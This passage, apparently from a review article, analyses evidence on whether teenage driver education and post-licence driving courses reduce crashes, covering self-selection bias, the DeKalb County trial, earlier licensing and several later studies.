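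Farmer and Wells also tried to correct for self-selection by comparing students who completed the lesson with 690 students of similar age, sex and neighbourhood who weren't offered it. The crash rate was 27% lower among those who took the lesson, but the difference was not statistically significant. Matching on neighbourhood can't do much about self-selection, because two families on the same street may have very different attitudes to a teenager's driving.

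Self-selection also affects comparisons between driving schools. Students who had taken basic driver education at other schools in the county had 54% more moving violations, but no more crashes, than students at the trial school who had no offer. The gap in violations was still about 50% when the comparison was restricted to similar neighbourhoods. The trial school employed current and former police officers, who may have taught their students to obey the law. Families who wanted their children to obey the law may also have been more likely to choose such a school.

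### The National Motorists Association's objection

The National Motorists Association (NMA), an American drivers' group that wants more education and less enforcement, accused the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of condemning the training on poor evidence. The NMA argued that Farmer had drawn a sweeping conclusion from results that were not statistically significant, and that low take-up reflects people's motivation, not the quality of the lesson.

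In the statement that the NMA quotes, Farmer said only that offering the course, even free, "isn't an effective way to prevent large numbers of teen crashes", and added that nobody knows what higher take-up would have shown. Both points would be fair if Farmer had called the lesson useless. But low take-up is good evidence for the narrower conclusion, because even an effective lesson prevents few crashes if few teenagers take it.

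Take-up depends on how organisers make the offer, so the Maryland result doesn't show that every free course would attract so few people. In a similar experiment in Portland, Oregon, in 1991, 622 of 1,018 students volunteered. Their high-school driving instructors recruited them, they trained with other students in the car, and the schools provided vans to the site.

The NMA also called it "preposterous" that advanced training might make drivers less safe, because people who seek it out want to become better and safer drivers. That motive weakens the NMA's case. People who are already keen to be safe should crash less than others even if the course teaches them nothing, so their good records are poor evidence that it works. Wanting to be safe also doesn't prevent overconfidence. A careful teenager can still overestimate their ability to control a skid after a skid lesson.

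### The BRAKES claim

The same problem affects a claim of a much larger benefit from BRAKES (Be Responsible and Keep Everyone Safe), a free American driving course for teenagers. Wardlaw (2024), in *Free Teen Driving School Reduces Crash Rates by Nearly 65%*, reports that its graduates are 64% less likely to crash in their first three years of driving. He attributes the figure to a researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, but he does not name the researcher or the study, or say who the graduates were compared with.

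The figure would be impressive if the researcher compared graduates with teenagers who had applied but not got a place. But if the comparison was with teenage drivers in general, much of the difference could come from the kind of families who sign up. Wardlaw, for example, had already bought his daughter four driving lessons beyond what California requires, and a car with good crash-test ratings and new tyres, before he made a ten-hour round trip to take her to the three-hour course. A teenager with parents like these would probably crash less than average even without the course.

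The Maryland figures suggest how much self-selection alone might contribute. Students who would have taken the lesson but weren't offered it had an estimated crash rate of 6.2, about 30% below the rate of those who turned it down. This rough figure comes from a different course and doesn't rule out an effect of BRAKES, but it shows that a large gap between graduates and other teenagers could exist before any training.

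Improved skid control seems unlikely to explain a 64% reduction, since Wardlaw saw his daughter recover from a skid only once in many attempts. The course also covers phone use, drink-driving and emergency braking, so it could help in other ways. Hamilton (2012), in *Supplementary Driver Training for New Drivers*, noted that nobody had yet formally evaluated how such courses affected teenage crash rates, despite claims that they reduced them.

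### Defensive driving and advanced tests

Many studies can agree and still be wrong if they share the same bias. In the 1960s, the US National Safety Council developed its Defensive Driving Course, eight hours of classroom teaching on hazards, following distance and how to avoid a head-on collision. Lund and Williams reviewed 14 studies of the course in 1985. According to Farmer and Wells's summary of the review, many of the studies found fewer crashes among graduates, but the methodologically strong ones found no consistent effect on crashes. The course was, however, associated with a 10% fall in traffic violations.

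Self-selection would produce this pattern, in which the benefit shrinks as the methods improve. A rigorous study could also miss a real benefit if it had too few drivers. But having more weak studies than strong ones doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Earlier studies of school driver education had the same problem. Of 17 studies that Brody and Stack summarised in 1954, 13 reported positive results. McGuire and Kersh showed in 1969 that graduates of driver education were more likely to be female, came from richer families and drove fewer miles than people who had learnt less formally. All three differences could lower their crashes per person even if the course had no effect.

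One way to reduce self-selection bias is to compare people who pass an advanced driving test with people who take it and fail, as Hoinville and colleagues did in 1972. Both groups volunteered for the test, so an interest in better driving no longer separates them. But those who pass may still be more careful or more experienced than those who fail. A lower crash rate among those who pass would be evidence that the test identifies safer drivers, but only weak evidence that preparing for it made them safer.

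### Which way self-selection pushes

Self-selection probably makes safety courses look better than they are and may make motor sport look worse. If careful people choose a safety course, they will have fewer crashes than others even if the course does nothing. If it makes them slightly worse drivers, they may still crash only about as often as everyone else. Graduates of advanced training in the Queensland survey crashed about as often as the control groups, so if they were more careful to begin with, the training may have increased their crash risk. Motor sport may attract people who already take risks, and they would tend to crash more than others even if racing had no effect on their driving.

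The direction of the self-selection bias may differ between courses, because not everyone attends out of caution. Hamilton reports the reasons that 56 American providers of extra training gave for their students' enrolment. Safety was the most common, cited by 86% of providers, and 82% said that parents made their children enrol. But 30% mentioned court orders, 20% the removal of penalty points and 20% thrill-seeking. These are shares of providers, not of students, so they don't show how many people came for each reason. Whatever its real effect, a course could look harmful if courts sent most of its drivers, or helpful if most were teenagers with anxious parents.

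## The DeKalb County trial of high-school driver education

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning course places at random. NHTSA paid for the largest such trial for learner drivers, which ran in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, Georgia, from December 1977 to June 1981 and cost more than $4 million. Graduates of its two courses had fewer crashes than other new drivers in their first months with a licence. But students given a course place got their licences sooner, and the number of crashes per student did not fall.

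### The two courses and the control group

NHTSA's researchers began in 1970 with a list of more than 1,700 things drivers do. They rated each one by how often it comes up, how likely drivers are to get it wrong, and how likely and how serious a resulting crash would be. Smith (1994) explains in *Research Agenda for an Improved Novice Driver Education Program* that they used these ratings to develop the Safe Performance Curriculum, the trial's full course. They also wrote a short course, the Pre-Driver Licensing course, which taught little more than a student needed to pass the driving test. Riley and McBride, in *Safe Performance Curriculum for secondary school driver education*, describe a pilot study that, like the later main trial, randomly assigned students to the full course, the short course or neither.

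The full course lasted about 70 hours according to de Winter and Kovacsova, or almost 80 according to Smith. The standard American course was half as long. Students spent about a third of the time in a car. They learned vehicle control and emergency manoeuvres on a practice range, then drove on public roads. The rest was classroom teaching, including sessions in simulators, where students "drove" along with a film. Students also practised with their parents.

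The short course took 20 to 30 hours. It had no modules on hazard perception, alcohol and drugs, or skid control, and it left most of the material on safe driving to reading assignments.

The control group got no driver education from their schools. The researchers expected these students to learn from parents, friends or commercial driving schools, so the trial compared school courses with other ways of learning to drive. It can't show what happens to people who get no instruction. Some control students may also have paid for lessons that taught much the same material as the short course, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

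Students could enter the trial from age 15 if they had no licence, were not already taking driver education and wanted a licence as soon as possible. The researchers balanced the three groups by school, sex, family background and grade point average (GPA). Ohlson and Stoke (1986), in *Driver Education in Virginia*, objected that all the students were volunteers, who may not have been typical of the county's teenagers. Using volunteers limits how widely the results apply, but it does not bias the comparison between groups, because students volunteered before they knew their group.

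NHTSA prepared the teaching more carefully than most school districts could. It set up four sites with practice ranges, and buses brought students from 24 high schools. The 25 instructors had ten weeks of training and taught both courses, so differences in teaching ability could not explain any difference in the courses' results. NHTSA expected a good, extensive course to cut young drivers' crashes by 10% to 15%, and expected the full course to do significantly better than the short one.

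### Test scores and crash records

The table gives the main results as de Winter and Kovacsova report them, with group sizes from Williams and colleagues. The licence figures cover everyone assigned to each group, but the crash and violation figures cover only students who got a licence and, in the two course groups, had finished their course.

| | Full course | Short course | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
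| Students assigned | 5,464 | 5,430 | 5,444 |
| Average score on a 56-question knowledge test | 48.2 | 44.4 | – |
| Correct behaviour on a 30-minute road test | 68.8% | 64.8% | 62.1% |
| Had a licence within six months of finishing the course or turning 16, whichever was later | 70.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Drivers in the six-month crash comparison | 3,545 | 3,375 | 4,135 |
| Crashes per driver in the first six months | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.122 |
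| Violations per driver in the first six months | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.175 |

The full course taught students more, but the gap between them and the control group on the road test was modest, at under seven percentage points. Only 459 students took this test, all after getting a licence.

The researchers found no significant difference in crashes or violations between everyone assigned to a course and everyone in the control group. But in the trial's final report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983) found that graduates of both courses had significantly fewer crashes and violations in their first six months of licensed driving. Based on the averages in the table, graduates had 16% or 17% fewer crashes than drivers in the control group. Ohlson and Stoke give a smaller reduction of 13%.

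Smith reports that the reduction in crashes had disappeared by the end of the first year, and the reduction in violations by 18 months.

The comparison between the two courses is better evidence about the value of skill than comparisons with the control group, because self-selection is less of a problem. Both sets of graduates had finished a course, and almost the same share of each had high grades. Graduates of the full course knew more and drove better on the test, yet they crashed as often as graduates of the short course. Each group had about 350 crashes, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. A rough calculation gives a range from 13% fewer crashes to 17% more for graduates of the full course.

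### Why crashes per driver can fall while crashes per student rise

If students without a licence don't drive, then

crashes per student = share of students with a licence × crashes per licensed driver

A course can affect both terms. Suppose that without a course 80% of students get a licence, and that with a course 90% do, but the trained drivers crash slightly less:

| | Share with a licence | Crashes per licensed driver | Crashes per student |
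|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 80% | 0.100 | 0.0800 |
| Course | 90% | 0.095 | 0.0855 |
| Effect of the course | 12.5% more | 5% fewer | 7% more |

This course would look like a modest success if judged by crashes per licensed driver, but harmful if judged by crashes per student, because it increased the number of students with licences. To avoid raising crashes per student, it would have to cut crashes per licensed driver by 11%, enough to cancel that increase.

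In the DeKalb County trial, multiplying each group's share of licensed students by its crashes per driver gives about 7.2 crashes per 100 students for the full course, 6.7 for the short course and 7.2 for the control group. Graduates of the full course had 16% fewer crashes per driver, but getting their licences earlier cancelled that advantage.

This calculation probably makes the courses look better than they were. It applies the graduates' crash rate to everyone in the course groups who got a licence, including students who dropped out. The dropouts seem to have had lower grades and may well have crashed more than the graduates. The formula also counts only whether a student has a licence at a given date, so it leaves out the fact that a student who gets a licence six months sooner has six more months in which to crash.

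By the final report, 90% of the sample had a licence, so the courses mainly changed when students started to drive. The gap in crashes per student should therefore shrink as more of the control group get licences, although crashes from the trained students' extra months of driving would remain on their records.

### The reanalyses

Lund, Williams and Zador (1986) reanalysed the data, adjusting for sex, GPA, parents' education and occupation, and the period in which each student took part. According to de Winter and Kovacsova, Lund and colleagues found that students assigned to the full course were 16% more likely than control students to get a licence, 11% more likely to have crashed and 8% more likely to have a traffic violation. They compared students by the group they were assigned to, so self-selection could not bias the result.

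Farmer and Wells report that a second reanalysis, by Davis (1990), also found significantly more crashes and violations per student in the trained group, and that both reanalyses attributed the increase to students getting their licences earlier. The figures from Lund and colleagues fit this explanation. If the full course raised the number of drivers by 16% and crashes by 11%, crashes per driver fell by about 4%. This is approximate, because the chance of having crashed is not the same as the number of crashes, but it suggests that the full course raised crashes without making students worse drivers.

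These findings differ from the original conclusion that crashes per student did not change significantly. One reason may be that the original analysis combined the two courses, which could hide an increase that occurred mainly in the full-course group. Smith explains that the courses were combined because too few students had yet driven for long. Lund and colleagues' model also accounted for differences between students that affect how often they crash, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

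In *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, Peck (1996) reviewed the original study and the reanalyses for California's Department of Motor Vehicles. He concluded that the training brought no safety benefit and increased teenage crashes by leading students to get licences earlier. In a later review, Peck (2011) also found evidence of a small, short-term fall in crashes and violations per licensed driver. The two conclusions are compatible because earlier licensing puts more teenagers on the road, which can raise their total crashes even if crashes per licensed driver fall slightly.

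Smith and Blatt (1987) followed the students for longer. When they checked the records again in 1986, 87% of the students had been driving for at least four years. Smith summarises what they found:

- Students assigned to the full course did not have significantly fewer crashes than the control group.
- Students assigned to the short course had about 6% fewer crashes, a small but significant difference.
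- Over six years, men from both courses had 9% or 10% fewer convictions for traffic offences, while women showed no difference.

The result for the short course is hard to explain, because there is no obvious reason why 20 hours of basic instruction should prevent more crashes than 70 hours of more thorough teaching. It may be a chance finding, since Smith and Blatt tested two courses on more than one outcome. It also doesn't show that the short course was better than the full one, because a statistically significant 6% fall may differ very little from a smaller, non-significant one.

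NHTSA stopped tracking the students because so many no longer held a Georgia licence. If those without one had moved away, their later crashes would not appear in Georgia's records. The missing crashes would bias the comparison only if one group had lost more students than another, but they would make any real effect harder to detect.

Later reviews can make the DeKalb trial look like several studies. Lonero and Mayhew (2010), in *Review of the Literature on Driver Education Evaluation*, describe a 1999 review by Vernick and colleagues that found no benefit from driver education. Three of its four randomised studies were a DeKalb report and two reanalyses of the same data. By contrast, a 1997 review by Mayhew and Simpson counted two DeKalb results in favour of driver education, the early result per licensed driver and the later one for the short course.

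### Per student or per licensed driver

The disagreement about what the trial found is largely about which students to compare. Comparing students by assigned group keeps the three groups as alike as they were at the start, so if one later has more crashes per student, the difference must be due to the course or to chance. This comparison also estimates the effect of offering the course, which is what a school board would want to know.

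Parents whose daughter will get her licence at 16 whatever happens may want to know only whether the course would make her a safer driver, regardless of whether it increases the number of other teenagers with licences. Crashes per licensed driver may not answer this reliably, because students decided for themselves whether to finish the course and when to get a licence. The six-month comparison included 76% of the control group but only 65% of the full-course group and 62% of the short-course group, because students in the course groups also had to finish a course. About 65% of the graduates of each course had high grades, compared with 60% of the drivers in the control group.

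This difference in grades is too small to explain the graduates' better records on its own. Even if students with low grades crashed twice as often as those with high grades, the difference in grades would give graduates of the full course only about 4% fewer crashes than the control group, but they had 16% fewer.

The graduates also drove less. In a telephone survey, among those who had driven the previous day, drivers from the full course reported an average of 21 miles, against 25 for the control group. If crashes rise with distance as slowly as the British and international estimates suggest, this difference would lower the graduates' crashes by another 5% to 8%. Lower mileage and the assumed effect of grades would together explain more than half of the gap. The rest could be due to a real benefit, chance, or unmeasured differences, such as how careful the students were. The difference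 in mileage may reflect self-selection, because control students who got a licence early without a school course may have been the ones who most needed or wanted to drive.

So the trial doesn't give parents a reliable answer. Researchers could get one from a trial in which every student gets a licence at the same age, because the course could then affect only how students drive and how much. Peck (2011) argued that graduated licensing has brought conditions closer to this by delaying licences for all teenagers. In Farmer and Wells's paraphrase, this reduces the difference in exposure between trained and untrained students.

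Some people object to counting earlier licences against a course. Ohlson and Stoke imagine a debate in which a supporter of driver education says that "any group of people that drives will have accidents" and that many young people need to drive. The supporter adds that, by the same logic, a state could make its roads safer by keeping licences from people of any age. The opponent replies that 16- and 17-year-olds are a special case because they have the highest risk and are less likely to need a car for work.

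The supporter has a fair point about mobility, which crashes per student don't measure. A county might reasonably accept a few more crashes so that teenagers can get to jobs and classes. That is a reason to help teenagers drive, but it doesn't support the claim that driver education makes them safer, which was the main argument schools and insurers had used to promote the courses.

### What the trial could have missed

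The trial could not reliably detect a difference in crashes smaller than about 15%, which was the top of the range NHTSA had hoped for, so it might easily have missed a 10% reduction.

Students who dropped out made any benefit harder to detect. Of the 10,894 students assigned to a course, 7,512 (69%) finished it and got a licence. If 90% of those assigned to a course got a licence, as in the whole sample, about three-quarters of the licensed drivers in the course groups had finished the course. A 15% fall in crashes among those who finished would appear as a fall of 11% or 12% across all the drivers in the course groups.

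Earlier licences would then reduce the benefit per student further. With 16% more licences, a course has to cut crashes per licensed driver by about 14% to keep crashes per student the same. A course could therefore have achieved much of the crash reduction NHTSA hoped for among the drivers it trained and still have failed on the trial's main measure.

The longer follow-up made a lasting effect easier to detect. After six years, 60% of the men and 46% of the women had had a reported crash. That was enough for groups of this size to show a lasting difference of about 5%, if few students had gone missing from the records. But a benefit confined to the first months would be much harder to find after six years, because the early advantage of course graduates was about two crashes per 100 drivers, and about 50 in every 100 had crashed by then.

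The trial is strong evidence against a large benefit. If the full course had halved the crashes of students who finished it, crashes per student would have fallen by more than a quarter, even after allowing for dropouts and earlier licences. None of the analyses found a reduction close to that size.

In 1981 Congress asked NHTSA to identify the most effective road-safety programmes. NHTSA left driver education off its list of priorities for federal grants, mainly because of the DeKalb trial. Many high schools dropped their courses in the same period. In New Jersey the share of schools offering driver education fell from 96% in 1976 to 40% in 1986. Lonero and Mayhew point out that nobody has shown whether the trial caused this decline or gave schools a convenient excuse for budget cuts.

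## Driver education and earlier licensing

The reanalyses of the DeKalb County trial attributed its extra crashes to students getting licences earlier, and school courses elsewhere may have had the same effect. A free school course saves families the cost of lessons and the trouble of arranging them, and in many states graduates could also get a licence younger than other teenagers.

Getting a licence later should prevent some crashes but only postpones others. Helman and colleagues describe Canadian data on 40,661 new drivers, whose crash rate fell by a third between their first and sixth months with a licence. The rate fell by 27% even among those aged 20 or over, so a teenager who waits until 18 still faces a higher risk in the first months of driving. But the youngest beginners have the highest risk, so starting later should reduce the total number of crashes.

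### Fatal crashes across 27 states

*Driver education and fatal crash involvement of teenaged drivers* (Robertson and Zador, 1978) compared 27 American states by the share of teenagers who took driver education in high school. In states that trained more 16- and 17-year-olds, far more people of that age had licences, but those licensed drivers were no less likely to be in a fatal crash. Robertson and Zador estimated that about 80% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who took the course got licences they would not otherwise have had at that age.

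The 1977 version of *Driver education and fatal crash involvement of teenaged drivers* attributed at least 2,000 extra fatal crashes a year to earlier licensing through driver education. It also found that later licensing did not affect the fatal crash rate per licensed driver at 18 and 19. If waiting had only postponed the crashes, that rate should have been higher in states where more 18- and 19-year-old drivers were beginners.

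The estimates of 80% and 2,000 both assume that training caused the extra licences. Peck (1978), in *IIHS Study on Driver Education*, objected that states that already licensed many teenagers could have had more reason to build large training programmes. In a rural state, for example, teenagers may need to drive whether or not the school teaches them. Robertson and Zador's method could not distinguish between these explanations, so their figures for extra licences and deaths are unreliable, even if some of the effect is real.

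### Connecticut towns that dropped the course

In 1976 Connecticut stopped paying for driver education in high schools. Nine school systems dropped the course while others kept it going with local money, which allowed a better test of its effects. *Crash involvement of teenaged drivers when driver education is eliminated* (Robertson, 1980) compared the communities that dropped the course with others of similar size that kept it. Where the course was dropped, the number of 16- and 17-year-olds who got licences fell substantially, and so did the number of crashes involving them. Helman and colleagues put the fall in crashes at 10% to 15%.

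This answers much of Peck's objection, because the state's decision came before the fall in licences. But each community chose whether to replace the state's money, and those that dropped the course may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected teenage driving.

A second objection is that Robertson gave no figures or significance tests comparing the fall in crashes with the change where courses continued, as Helman and colleagues point out, drawing on a 2006 review by Clinton and Lonero. If teenage crashes were falling across the state, dropping the course would account for only part of the 10% to 15% fall.

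The fall is also much smaller than the national estimate would predict. If three-quarters of young drivers in these towns had been taking the course, and 80% of those students had then waited until 18, the number of drivers aged 16 and 17 would have fallen by 60%, and crashes by a similar amount. Many students probably learned another way, such as at a commercial driving school. The Connecticut results therefore support the claim that school courses lead teenagers to get licences earlier, but the effect is smaller than Robertson and Zador had estimated.

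In a 1999 review of nine studies published between 1978 and 1990, researchers at Johns Hopkins University concluded that driver education courses are associated with a greater risk of crashing because they let teenagers get licences at a younger age (Education Week, 1999).

### The Cochrane review

In their systematic review for Cochrane, *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, Roberts and Kwan (2001) left out studies like these and pooled only randomised trials. Three trials met their criteria. In the table, the risk ratio is the share of the course group who crashed divided by the share of the control group who did.

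| | DeKalb County, US | Christchurch, New Zealand | Melbourne, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 16,338 high-school students | 848 students aged 15 to 18 | 779 male learners aged 17 to 19 |
| Effect on licensing | 87% with a course got a licence, 84% without | Men took 111 days with the course, 300 without; women 105 and 415 | No data |
| Crashed, with a course | 27.5% | 16.0% | 42% |
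| Crashed, without a course | 26.7% | 14.5% | 42% |
| Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09) | 1.10 (0.76 to 1.59) | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23) |
| Weight in the pooled result | 92.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% |

The pooled risk ratio for crashes was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08). The trials support Roberts and Kwan's conclusion that courses lead to earlier licences, with no evidence that they reduce crashes. The courses may modestly increase crashes, as Roberts and Kwan suggested, but the interval also includes a small decrease. The DeKalb County trial supplies 92% of the weight, so the review adds very little to what that trial had already shown.

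The three trials also measured different things. The Melbourne researchers counted crashes only from the day a man got his licence, so their result excludes any effect of getting a licence sooner. Their trial is closer to a test of whether training makes better drivers, and it found no difference.

The risk ratio in the Christchurch trial may make the course look less effective than it was. The researchers followed students for up to 18 months from enrolment. At the average delays in the table, by the end of that period men in the course group would have held a licence for about 1.8 times as long as men in the control group, and women for about 3.3 times as long. The course group was only 10% more likely to have crashed, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is 59%. Trained students may therefore have had fewer crashes per month with a licence. This evidence is weak, because only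 33 control students crashed and the control students may have driven a good deal before they were licensed. But it fits the DeKalb finding that a course can help drivers a little and still not lower the number of teenagers who crash.

Roberts and Kwan were concerned about a British government policy of sending driving examiners into schools to give 50-minute talks on lessons, tests and road safety, with no driving. They calculated that if the talks raised the number of licensed teenagers by just 2%, another 27 might be killed or seriously injured each year. They recommended that schools offer driver education only as part of a randomised trial. They searched again in 2006 and found no new trials to add. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview of systematic reviews, still included their review for school courses.

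### Graduated licensing and early-exit discounts

In the 1990s, partly because of these disappointing results, American states turned to graduated licensing, which gives new drivers full rights in stages. Learners first drive only with an adult, then alone under limits, such as no late-night driving, until they qualify for a full licence. Such a system can stop a course from letting people get their licences earlier if it sets the same minimum age and learner period for everyone.

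Some licensing systems give course graduates a time discount, letting them finish a stage early as a reward for taking the course. Evaluators of some Canadian schemes found higher crash rates among drivers who had used the discount. Part of the reason is probably that the discount replaces months of supervised driving with unsupervised driving. In the Canadian data that Helman and colleagues describe, learners crashed very rarely compared with newly licensed drivers, so each month replaced adds crashes unless the course makes up for it later. Self-selection may also contribute, because the teenagers who use a discount may be those most eager to drive.

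In Oregon, taking a driver education course cuts the supervised practice a teenager needs for a license from 100 hours to 50. In the AAA Foundation's study there, course graduates still had fewer crashes and citations than other teenagers. However, they had chosen to take the course, so the result does not show that the course made up for 50 fewer hours of practice.

### Nebraska

Nebraska's rules allow a cleaner comparison than most between teenagers who take driver education and those who do not, because taking the course does not let them get a permit any earlier. At 16, teenagers can get a provisional permit, which lets them drive alone with some restrictions. To qualify, they must either take a driver education course or hand in a signed log of 50 hours' supervised driving. The course usually consists of 20 hours in a classroom and five at the wheel.

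*Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations* (Shell, Newman and colleagues, 2015) analysed the records of 151,880 teenagers, nearly everyone who got this permit between 2003 and 2010. Just over half had taken the course. The table shows the percentage of each group with at least one crash or violation.

| | Course, first year | Log, first year | Course, second year | Log, second year |
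|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 11.1 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Crash with injury or death | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Any violation | 10.4 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 20.9 |

After Shell and colleagues adjusted for sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood income, urban or rural home and age at getting the permit, teenagers with a log had 1.22 times the odds of a crash in the first year and 1.14 times in the second. With so many drivers, chance is not a plausible explanation. Differences in wealth or ethnicity do not explain the first-year gap either, because the adjustment widened it slightly, from an unadjusted ratio of 1.19.

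The records did not measure how careful the teenagers were or how far they drove. The violations suggest that the two groups differed in more than their training. Course graduates were 43% less likely to have a violation in the first year but only 14% less likely to crash. Before adjustment, teenagers with a log were also nearly three times as likely as graduates to have an alcohol offence in the first year. After adjustment, their odds were 1.63 times as high. Family background seems a more likely cause of much of this difference than the course, although five hours at the wheel and a classroom unit on alcohol could have had some effect on drinking and driving. Family background could also lower crashes.

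Shell and colleagues argue that the AAA Foundation's Oregon study makes this less of a worry, because adjusting for psychological differences changed its results little once the researchers had allowed for demographic ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but a questionnaire may not measure whatever leads a family to choose a course over a log. No one checks how much practice a log represents, either. If some parents signed for hours that never took place, then in those cases the study compared a course with very little preparation.

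The course graduates were also about two months younger on average when they got their permits. If the course caused this, the extra driving would offset part of the benefit. Summed over the two years, course graduates had about 2.9 fewer crash-involved drivers per 100 than teenagers with a log. Two extra months of driving at the second-year rate would add about 1.5 per 100. This rough estimate suggests that the course could still have a net benefit per teenager, though the age gap may itself be due to self-selection.

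### Ohio drivers licensed before and after 18

Ohio requires people under 18 to complete 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of supervised practice before they can get a licence. These requirements end at 18. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this age cutoff in *Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety* to study crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody in a driver's first year. Their data cover about 133,000 people under 25 who got a first licence between 2017 and 2019.

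Severe crashes involved 126 of about 94,300 trained drivers (0.13%) and 234 of about 38,900 untrained drivers (0.60%). For a closer comparison, Dong and colleagues compared trained drivers who had passed the road test at the first attempt with 1,825 untrained drivers who had also passed first time. The untrained drivers had got a learner's permit at 17 and a licence soon after turning 18. After adjusting for sex, neighbourhood income, urban or rural area and travel time to a driving school, the researchers found that the trained drivers had about 70% lower odds of a severe crash.

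The figure is imprecise because, judging by the published standard errors, it rests on only about eight severe crashes among the untrained drivers. The same standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 86% lower odds.

The larger problem is that the groups differed in more than training. Drivers licensed before 18 could not drive at night or carry many passengers, limits that did not apply to those who waited. Dong and colleagues found that people licensed between 16 and 17 had fewer severe crashes than those licensed between 17 and 18. This would be expected if much of the benefit came from the limits, since the younger group spent their whole first year under them. Dong and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the rest of the system, and that teenagers who took the course may have been more safety-conscious. They also had no data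 on mileage.

In the study's favour, the untrained drivers were older, and greater maturity should have given them fewer crashes. Earlier Ohio research on crashes of all kinds found the highest rate among people licensed at 18, who didn't have to take training. Their rate was higher than that of trained drivers aged 16 and 17, but lack of training can't explain why it was also higher than that of new drivers aged 19 to 24, who had no training requirement either.

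A compulsory course can delay licensing, whereas a free, optional school course tends to bring it forward. In Ohio, about 29% of the new drivers had got their licence at 18 or later without the training, and some of them had probably waited to avoid its cost.

This may help explain why Levy (1990), as summarised by Shell and colleagues, found slightly fewer deaths among people aged 15 to 17 in states that made driver education compulsory. Robertson and Zador had looked at how many teenagers took a course, not whether the course was compulsory. A Danish evaluation found fewer crashes after training became compulsory, but it did not account for the possibility that people had started driving later because of the expense. The explanation doesn't fit Quebec, where researchers found a negative effect after a similar change.

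Shell and colleagues also cite a comparison of 46 US states and 11 Canadian provinces. Compulsory driver education for learners was associated with a 34.5% lower relative risk of death at age 18, but no reduction at 16 or 19. A course that made beginners safer should have helped at 16, when many American teenagers start to drive alone, so the result at 18 may be due to chance or to some other difference between the licensing systems.

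### Whether the earlier-licensing effect has weakened

Peck later argued that graduated licensing reduces the problem by delaying everyone, and the Nebraska figures fit this argument. Course graduates in Nebraska got their permits about two months before other teenagers. In Christchurch, which had no graduated licensing, the gap was six months for men and ten for women. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two places differ in many other ways and Nebraska's teenagers chose whether to take the course. The argument also applies only to systems that treat everyone alike, because letting course graduates finish early brings the licensing gap back.

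Walshe, Romer and colleagues are running a randomised trial in Pennsylvania, which has graduated licensing but does not require formal training. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (2025) describes their plan to assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to six hours with a professional instructor, a two-hour online course in hazard anticipation, or a two-hour online course on car maintenance and seat belts that teaches no driving skills. Enrolment began in August 2024, and they expect to finish collecting the main data in December 2027.

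With 333 people in each group, the trial is far too small to compare crashes reliably. Its main measure of safety is hard braking per 100 miles, recorded by a phone app during the first two months with a licence. Counting per mile solves the old problem of not knowing how much people drove, but it leaves out any harm from starting to drive sooner. Walshe and colleagues could measure that separately, because they follow each learner from permit to licence. Pennsylvania requires 65 hours of practice before the test whichever course a learner takes, which limits how much sooner a course can lead to a licence.

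## Trials of advanced driving courses and motorcycle training

Trials of courses for licensed drivers avoid the problem that complicates the evidence on teenage learners, because these courses cannot help anyone get a first licence sooner. Ker, Roberts and colleagues (2008) reviewed randomised trials of such courses in *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*. Cochrane first published the review in 2003, and a journal article by Ker and colleagues (2005) gives the same pooled results.

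The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned the review by Ker and colleagues because road crashes were its most common cause of injury at work and it wanted to know whether its staff driving courses worked. The researchers measured crashes and offences but not driving skill, because they could not be certain that better skill meant fewer crashes. They found 24 trials, 23 from the United States and one from Sweden, and could pool the results of 21. A relative risk below 1 means a lower risk for drivers who took the course.

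| Outcome | Trials | Drivers | Pooled relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offences | 19 | 309,624 | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) |
| Crashes | 15 | 282,704 | 0.98 (0.96 to 1.01) |
| Injury crashes | 4 | 59,089 | 1.12 (0.88 to 1.41) |

Drivers assigned to a course were 2% less likely to crash than control drivers, with a confidence interval from 4% less likely to 1% more likely. About 12% of the control drivers crashed during the follow-up, so a 2% reduction would mean one fewer driver crashing for roughly every 400 assigned to a course. Ker and colleagues conclude that the trials exclude "even modest benefits", which is a fair description of the average effect of the courses tested.

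The review's figure for injury crashes, a possible 12% increase with training, is probably wrong. It comes mainly from one Californian trial, in which trained drivers appear to have 1.51 times the risk of the others. That trial had 14,700 drivers in three trained groups, but the review seems to have divided the injury crashes of all three groups by the 9,800 drivers in only two. With all 14,700 drivers included, the trial's relative risk is 1.01, and the pooled relative risk also falls to about 1.01, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.11. The results of the four trials then no longer differ significantly.

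Ker and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when disappointing results are less likely to be published. Large trials tend to be published whatever their results, so small published trials look better than large ones. The four smallest trials in the crash analysis, with 133 to 1,320 drivers, found reductions of 13% to 27%, none statistically significant. The three largest, with 24,000 to 95,000 drivers, found a reduction of 1% or none. Self-selection may also have contributed to the small trials' larger reductions, because two of the four left out drivers who skipped their meeting or did not finish their course.

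Many of the trials did not assign drivers strictly at random. Ker and colleagues judged that only one adequately hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling drivers. Several assigned drivers by the last digits of their licence numbers, which anyone could look up. In one trial, traffic-court judges were reluctant to put drivers with the worst records in the control group. In another, 32% of the drivers who should have been controls took the course by mistake, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Given these faults, the 4% fall in offences may not be real.

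### What the courses in the review taught

Twenty of the 24 trials tested remedial courses for drivers with many offences or crashes, and four tested advanced courses for other drivers. A control group is especially important in trials of remedial courses, because drivers selected after an unusually bad year will usually do better the next year, with or without a course.

Six trials supply 81% of the weight in the pooled result for crashes:

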